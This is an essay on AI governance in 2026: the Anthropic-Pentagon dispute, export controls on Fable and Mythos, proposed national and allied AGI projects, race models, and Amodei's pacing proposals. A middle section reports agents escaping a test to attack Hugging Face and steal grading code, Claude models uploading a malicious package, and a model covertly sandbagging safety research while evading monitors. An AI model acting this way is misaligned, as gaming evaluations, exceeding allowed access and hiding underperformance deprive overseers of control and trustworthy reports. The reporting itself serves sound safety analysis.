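Hegseth's best argument to Anthropic was that no supplier should hold a veto over his department. It is true that nobody elected Amodei, but Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it was withholding its own product rather than vetoing a policy. Congress could also settle the matter by legislating on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

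The dispute also shows how little protection one company's refusal gives. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A June directive then required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. A refusal stops the government only if every capable company joins in. Anthropic did bring the argument into the open, where judges and voters could follow it, which would have been much harder for engineers in a secret state laboratory.

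### How allies lost Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted cyber defenders, had fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

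Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case, Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but if it is right, the US government denied its allies an ability that China already had.

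The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and received an offer in early June, but lost it within days, according to Chatham House. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access like everyone else. Keir Starmer's government asked for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quotes a source who gave the request "zero chance". Politicians as far apart politically as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, according to Shamir (2026) in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*.

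On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a select group of American companies and agencies. Meanwhile, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos while Anthropic worked out wider access with the government.

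In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

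The government had a reasonable case for acting early, since withdrawing a model after a successful cyberattack doesn't undo the damage. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and set out in law. But Washington didn't consult its allies about the order. An ally that relies on an American lab needs the goodwill of both the company and the Commerce Department, and it can lose access to the model in an afternoon. According to RUSI, British companies including BAE Systems have since announced plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI expects other countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

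### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Government review of new models is still voluntary. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies can offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, but the threshold for which models are covered is classified. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind the order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

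The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

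1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

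Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. But a government supervisor can fine or shut down a bank that ignores its auditors, whereas the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers lets anyone outside a company stop a release. The signers acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Amodei had asked for more in June, in his *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants independent testers to examine every sufficiently large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block a release, only over those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. He writes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He would therefore leave private labs in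 charge of building AI and have the labs and the government check each other.

### Aschenbrenner's Project and the Genesis Mission

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected private control of AI development to end once officials understood what was coming. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared letting a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would build them an enormous computing cluster.

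He didn't think this required formal nationalisation. The labs might work for the government as Lockheed Martin does, or join cloud companies and the state in a joint venture. He wanted the project mainly because he thought start-ups couldn't protect their secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that a technology with such military power belonged under an established chain of command.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their suppliers its highest priority rating, so that their orders went to the front of the queue. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, private companies would still have owned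 the models, as they do now, but with much more government funding.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of that project, is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers will use the platform to train scientific models and automate experiments. Representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, attended the first official meeting that December (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*).

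The Genesis Mission gives the state computing power and a reason to work closely with the labs, and a later government could build on that. But it is much closer to a large research programme than to Aschenbrenner's Project. Its purpose is to speed up science, not to reach AGI first, and it leaves the companies separate, free to compete and in control of their frontier models.

A national project would in principle answer to voters, but secrecy could remove almost all of that accountability. Congress funded the Manhattan Project though very few members knew what it was. Harry Truman, who had led a Senate inquiry into wartime spending, got a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president.

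### Bengio's labs, CERN and Intelsat

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed an international alternative in "AI and Catastrophic Risk" (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023). He called for a network of non-profit laboratories with public funding and oversight by several governments. They would study how to build safe AI and defend against AI that had escaped control or fallen into the wrong hands. He wanted several labs so that if one made a disastrous mistake or a government seized it, the others could respond. Some findings would have to stay secret because an attacker could use them too.

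Other proposals are modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European public laboratory that would work on trustworthy AI alongside private companies.

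CERN's rules would suit the entente strategy badly. Each member state has one vote, although the rich ones pay far more. The United States isn't a member, and it would be unlikely to contribute most of the chips in return for the same vote as Portugal. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, which a coalition trying to keep rivals behind could not accept.

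Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer fit. Eleven countries founded it in 1964, with votes in proportion to investment, and the American company Comsat began with about 61 per cent. Important decisions needed votes exceeding the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. That put the threshold at about 73.5 per cent, so Comsat had to win about a third of the votes held by the other members, who could not pass these decisions without it. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 tied shares to each member's use of the satellites and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. Countries that hadn't joined could still buy the service.

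In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed Intelsat as a model for AGI. In a later sketch, MacAskill gave the United States slightly more than half the votes and included other English-speaking allies and key chip-supplying countries among the founders. The United States seems far more likely to agree to this than to CERN's rules. Allies would also get the formal say they now lack.

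Unlike a departing member of Intelsat, which couldn't take its share of a satellite with it, a country that left an AI consortium might keep a complete copy of the model. The members could prevent this by keeping all the copies in the United States, but the American government could then cut the others off, whatever their voting shares.

### How the three versions compare

| | Private labs | National project | Allied consortium |
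|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Already running | Faster after a difficult merger | Slowest to start |
| Security against theft | Depends on each company | Potentially best | More governments to vet |
| Concentration of power | Several competing centres | One centre under the president | One centre under several governments |
| Allied trust | Low after June 2026 | Low without binding promises | Highest, if votes and access are real |
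| Ability to slow down | Weak | Strong, if leaders want to | Strong, if members agree |

A merger could speed up development by pooling chips. If four equal companies put all their chips into one training run, it could be four times as large. The compute in the largest runs is growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, so this would equal about one year of growth. The gain would come only once, and moving researchers, settling ownership and getting security clearances could easily use up much of that year. An allied treaty would take even longer. The satellite consortium Intelsat needed nine years to replace its interim rules with permanent ones, while Anthropic expects powerful AI by 2028.

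Whether merging companies into a single project reduces the risk of theft depends on whether spies would gain from stealing any company's model or only the leader's. Suppose that each of four companies has a 10 per cent chance each year of having its model stolen, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses its model in a given year is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent. A merged project with a 20 per cent annual risk would be safer if any of the four models were worth stealing, but if only the leading company's were, merging would double the risk from 10 to 20 per cent.

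Military security has also failed. Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The allied mission added a leak, but an entirely American project would have had one too, because Theodore Hall, an American, also passed on secrets.

Aschenbrenner wanted an inner circle of allies modelled on the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain joined the American bomb project. Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Three years later Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation, even with Britain, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. An executive agreement like this one therefore gives allies little protection. They would be safer with a treaty, and safer still with a working copy of the model on their own chips, although each extra copy gives spies another target.

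**Slowing down.** A company that pauses can lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and an agreement among companies to pause together could raise problems under competition law. A national project would have no domestic competitor, so its leaders could take more time for safety work, but they could also decide that competition with China left no time for it. In a consortium using the Intelsat rule, a minority could stop a dangerous training run if continuing required a supermajority, or keep it going if stopping required one.

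### One Western project or several

In a December 2024 Forethought paper, *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Competition between labs limits what any one of them can do. Each has a reason to sell its best models widely, so outsiders have access to AI nearly as good as the leaders'. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. The few people who ran it would then have a huge advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else, and they would probably have close ties to the military. Hadshar and Davidson found the other effects of centralising less clear. Merging the labs would end the race between American companies but might provoke China into starting its own centralised project. A single project might be easier to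 guard, but the government could also help several companies improve their security.

Supporters of a merger can reply that competition may not last. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, one company could pull far ahead, and its owners would have the same kind of power as a merged project, without a public mandate. It might be better to create a monopoly deliberately, with rules and inspectors, than to get one by accident. With several labs, the most reckless one can also cause a disaster for everybody.

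This reply is strongest if a single winner is likely anyway, which nobody can yet know. The events of 2026 support Hadshar and Davidson on concentration of power. A federal court found that the government had tried to cripple a company for criticising it. In a merged project, officials willing to do that would control the country's best models directly, and a dissenting researcher would have no rival lab to join. An allied consortium would reduce this risk because foreign governments could object, but there is little sign that Washington wants one.

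Congress could secure some of the benefits of a merger without merging the labs. It could set one security standard for every frontier lab and let a regulator halt a dangerous training run at any of them, so that no company lost ground by stopping alone. That would amount to licensing, which the executive order of 2 June explicitly avoids, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks had made sure that the order avoided licensing.

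## Whether a lead buys time to make AI safe

A regulator with the power to halt a dangerous training run would still have to decide how long the country could wait. Supporters of the entente strategy think this depends on the size of the lead. If the leading developer is a year ahead when its models become dangerous, it can spend most of that year on alignment and security and still finish first. If a rival is only a week behind, the developer would lose first place by spending two more weeks on testing. On this view, people who fear losing control of AI should want the democracies to be far ahead.

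A lead buys time to make AI safe only if the leader is willing to give up that lead, because the rival catches up during the months the leader spends on safety. The leader must also still be ahead when the dangerous stage arrives, and the lead must be long enough for the safety work to achieve something.

### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark argues that racing leads to disaster whoever is ahead. If the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so probably nobody will be able to control the first AGI. Tegmark calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because both sides lose, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

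He expected AGI to arrive before anyone knew how to control it. Forecasts of AGI had moved closer by decades within a few years, with no comparable progress on control. Companies mostly trained their models not to say bad things, which he compared to teaching a committed Nazi to keep his views to himself. He expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He rejected the idea that a company might be hiding its plan from competitors, because a company that lost the race would want the winner to have the plan too.

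Tegmark overstates the first step when he writes that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. American companies have raced towards AGI since he wrote that, but China's main AI plan still doesn't mention AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) claim more modestly that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and they deny that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Racing could also make governments willing to accept more risk. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

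It is less clear whether AGI must arrive before the means to control it. Tegmark's argument works well against a developer that goes as fast as it can until it reaches AGI. But he doesn't consider a developer with a large lead, which could stop just short of AGI and use its existing models to work on control. One reader also replied that his evidence of deceptive AI was thin because the developers in some of the cited examples hadn't tried to prevent deception, which was a fair point in 2024.

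Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, which people can control and use for particular goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Companies could sell any AI tool that met national safety standards, as they do with medicines and aircraft. The most dangerous systems would need numerical guarantees. He cites the limits for jet engines (a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour) and nuclear reactors (a meltdown risk below 0.0001 per cent per year). The standards would cover developing AGI as well as selling it. He expects each government to adopt them for its own benefit, then harmonise them with those of other countries. He thinks AGI will be worth waiting another couple of decades for, if necessary.

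Nobody has data on AGI comparable to the tests and long experience in flight that engineers use to estimate an engine's failure rate, and a capable model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. For now, then, the standard would amount to a ban, which Tegmark accepts. But a government will impose a ban on itself only if it shares his view of the danger, and one country's ban doesn't stop the others. A reader responded to Tegmark's claim that the only winning move is not to play by proposing an agreement instead.

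### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how much caution a lead makes possible. In the two-team version, each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the higher score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

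A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind the other team succeeding, and if *e* = 1, it considers that as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to

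*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. This is the best formal support for the entente strategy's premise, since a leader with twice the lead can be twice as safe. But halving the enmity helps just as much. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers it to 40 per cent.

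The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances for two teams. A larger *µ* means that skill counts for more and cutting corners on safety counts for less.

| *µ* | *e* | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
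| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Teams that know both take risks when the capabilities are close, and teams that know only their own take risks when it is low.

The present looks most like the last column. American and Chinese companies publish test results, and anyone can download the best Chinese models. Enmity is also high, at least among people who think a Chinese victory could mean permanent dictatorship. That belief is the main argument for wanting a lead, but in the model it reduces how much safety a given lead provides.

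The model also assumes, unrealistically, that the first AI settles everything and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, one AI system follows another, and a careless follower could do great harm. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later model in which better performance makes winning more likely but does not guarantee it. In that model, races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly increases the chance of winning.

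People also took risks to keep up in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants chose between safe and unsafe moves, and each unsafe move raised their own risk of a setback. Their general appetite for risk alone didn't explain their choices. They reacted to their opponent's moves and to the fear of falling behind, and early habits tended to persist. But they risked only their own results, while an AI disaster would also harm the other side.

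Labs within the United States also compete with one another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs, each of which gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, with a chance of about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are illustrations, not predictions.

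One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because its rivals slow down less than it does. A seven-month US lead over China is of little use to an American company whose American competitor is one month behind.

### Three failures of alignment in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity problems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI said that five agents built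 on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins of its own between 30 July and 9 September and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each case, Claude models entered real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. These cases are milder than OpenAI's because Anthropic had given the models false information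 about their environment.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when they were framed as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

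The shortfall coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. But the model didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The shortfall grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

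This is a problem for any plan to buy time, because companies intend to use AI for much of the alignment research they would do then. If the gap of 10 to 16 applied to all such research, a year of it would yield only seven and a half months' worth of results. That is a crude extrapolation from one model and one set of tasks, and OpenAI may be able to fix the problem through training. But if a company's monitors don't detect the shortfall, the company can't allow for it in its plans.

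OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of every Chinese developer when these failures happened, and their closest competitors were American, so none of the failures happened because a company was desperate to catch up with China. Their lead allowed them to be more careful but didn't ensure that they were.

### Amodei's pacing essays

That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

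In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to gain its lead partly by "scaling quickly". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he writes that companies must improve their models more slowly. They would not stop training altogether, but would leave enough time to align and safeguard each model and for outsiders to confirm that they had done so.

He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

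He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers have something to study. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels, if companies used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

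1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where such an agreement would raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

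Amodei didn't give up the other half of the entente strategy. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that his essay proposing a slowdown also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Its main announcement, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei writes that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,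 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and general pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

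Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chip controls that Amodei supports. In this version of the strategy, the coalition still slows its rivals, but it also uses its lead to slow its own development.

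### Spending 7, 12 or 24 months

Amodei thinks the United States can keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Whether it can depends on the size of the lead. Most estimates fall between four and nine months. Jake Sullivan put it at six in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so seven months is a reasonable starting estimate.

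A leader that is *L* months ahead can stop for *L* months before an independent rival catches up. It could instead run at half speed for 2*L* months, but it would make *L* months' worth of progress in that time, so it would still gain only *L* months for safety. A seven-month lead therefore gives the leader at most seven months for safety, however it spreads out the slowdown.

The leader would then have no lead left, and the entente strategy needs one afterwards to set terms. Suppose the leader keeps three months in reserve. If spies steal its newest work during the slowdown, the rival jumps forward. But Chinese companies also learn from American models and research, so their progress may slow when American progress does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count this as a benefit of slowing down at home. The table shows how many extra months the leader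 gains under some invented assumptions.

| Assumptions | 7-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader spends the whole lead | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| Leader keeps 3 months | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Leader keeps 3 months, and the rival steals work worth 4 months | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Leader keeps 3 months and stands still, and the rival slows to three-quarters speed | 5 | 12 | 28 |

So a seven-month lead doesn't give the leader even the shorter of Amodei's two periods. A 12-month lead is just enough if the leader gives up its whole advantage or the rival depends heavily on copying. A 24-month lead, the top of the range Anthropic hopes for by 2028, gives the leader more than a year in every row. But if the rival steals a complete copy of the newest model, even that lead is gone in a day. It therefore makes sense that Amodei decided to spend part of the six-week delay on protecting the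 weights, and that he wants to combine pacing with tighter export controls.

In Gan's model, which gives rough estimates, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If the leader stops just before the dangerous period, and nothing goes wrong while it waits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 63 per cent with four extra months, 47 per cent with nine and 20 per cent with 21. If the initial chance is 25 per cent, it falls to about 18, 12 and 5 per cent. These results depend on alignment research making steady progress, which is not guaranteed.

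The value of a lead also depends on when the leader uses it. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger in an 18-month race falls in the last three months. A leader that uses up its lead a year too early still learns something about safety, but it learns from weaker models and has no lead left when the danger is greatest.

Ordinary safety rules cost far less than a slowdown. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander (2025) looked at bills that required companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He guessed that such tests might cost a company $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him to allow ten times as much for staff and delay, or about 1 per cent of training costs.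 He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location.

If the rules raised costs by 2 per cent, a tenfold American advantage in compute would fall to about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even a 20 per cent rise in costs would shorten it by only one to two months. Alexander argues that people who worry about losing to China should worry much more about chip sales, which could cut the advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

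This is a good answer to anyone who cites China as a reason to oppose testing and disclosure. But Alexander was considering rules that hardly slow anyone down, so his argument doesn't show that America could take an extra year without losing its lead.

### How much delay the pacing measures buy

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project put Anthropic's measures into its forecasting model. In the model, the six-week training delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

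Waiting periods do more, because they apply to one model after another. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran similar calculations with the same group's latest model. The last column refers to superintelligence and the middle one to somewhat weaker AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work, except in the first row.

| Measure | AI Futures Project | Gould and Bostock |
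|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days, until dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 5 months | – |

Even the longer waits add less than half a year, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide his extra year or two.

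A seven-month lead with three months kept in reserve happens to allow a delay of roughly three and a half to five months. Amodei's waiting period is therefore about the longest the United States could adopt without a larger lead or China's cooperation. All these forecasts have wide ranges, and they assume the wait applies to every improvement, however small. They also measure only the delay and leave out its benefits. For example, Anthropic could use six weeks to stop a theft that would have shortened its lead by much more.

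### Too much or too little

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by providing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that pacing AI development would hurt America's chances of both. Amodei wants someone to remain in charge of each new model and be able to withdraw it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Meanwhile, users downloaded Alibaba's open model Qwen three billion times in six months.

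The point about open models is serious if winning means market share. In the race to superintelligence, how much China gains depends on the measure taken. If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic's training delay gives China two or three days, and China loses some of that gain because it has less to copy. But if a slowdown really lasted a year, Leavy's objection would be correct given the present lead, unless China slowed down too.

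Other critics think Amodei offers far too little. After the first essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the critical point, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to a delay of 84 days.

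According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right about the timing, a plan to build a 24-month lead by 2028 would come too late.

The second objection is about who would slow AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the first essay. Amodei answers that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pulls them towards superintelligence,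 and that its best practices are still inadequate.

A law binding every American company would deal with part of this. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies would first have to agree on what to limit, such as abilities or computing power, and how to check compliance. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to coordination and turn the agreement into binding rules. In September Trump indicated he wasn't interested. The White House accord signed later that month sets up audits but doesn't limit the speed of development, and Gan finds that it wouldn't slow the race because each lab would gain as much from speed as before.

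Lifland disagrees with Amodei most about how long alignment will take. He expects that reducing risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, and no lead that anyone has measured or proposed is that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while slowing China by other means.

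## Whether a rival would accept the coalition's terms

The slowdown Lifland wants would need China's agreement. So would the last step of the entente strategy, in which a rival that can't catch up accepts the coalition's terms. Supporters have written far more about how to gain the lead than about what those terms would be.

### What supporters have asked for so far

Corr quotes Amodei, who in 2024 wanted the coalition's worst adversaries to "give up competing with democracies". Corr thought Beijing might even lift its censorship voluntarily if the benefits of AI were large enough.

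By May 2026 Anthropic was writing of "favorable terms with authoritarian states". In the 2028 scenario it hopes for, the United States has the leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on three subjects, but Anthropic doesn't name a demand for any of them. In September Amodei added the possibility of a coordinated slowdown.

| Proposal | What Beijing would do | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Give up competing with democracies | AI's benefits, and no fight with a stronger opponent |
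| Corr, 2025 | Stop aggression against its neighbours | AI-enhanced civilian goods and services |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade | Not stated |
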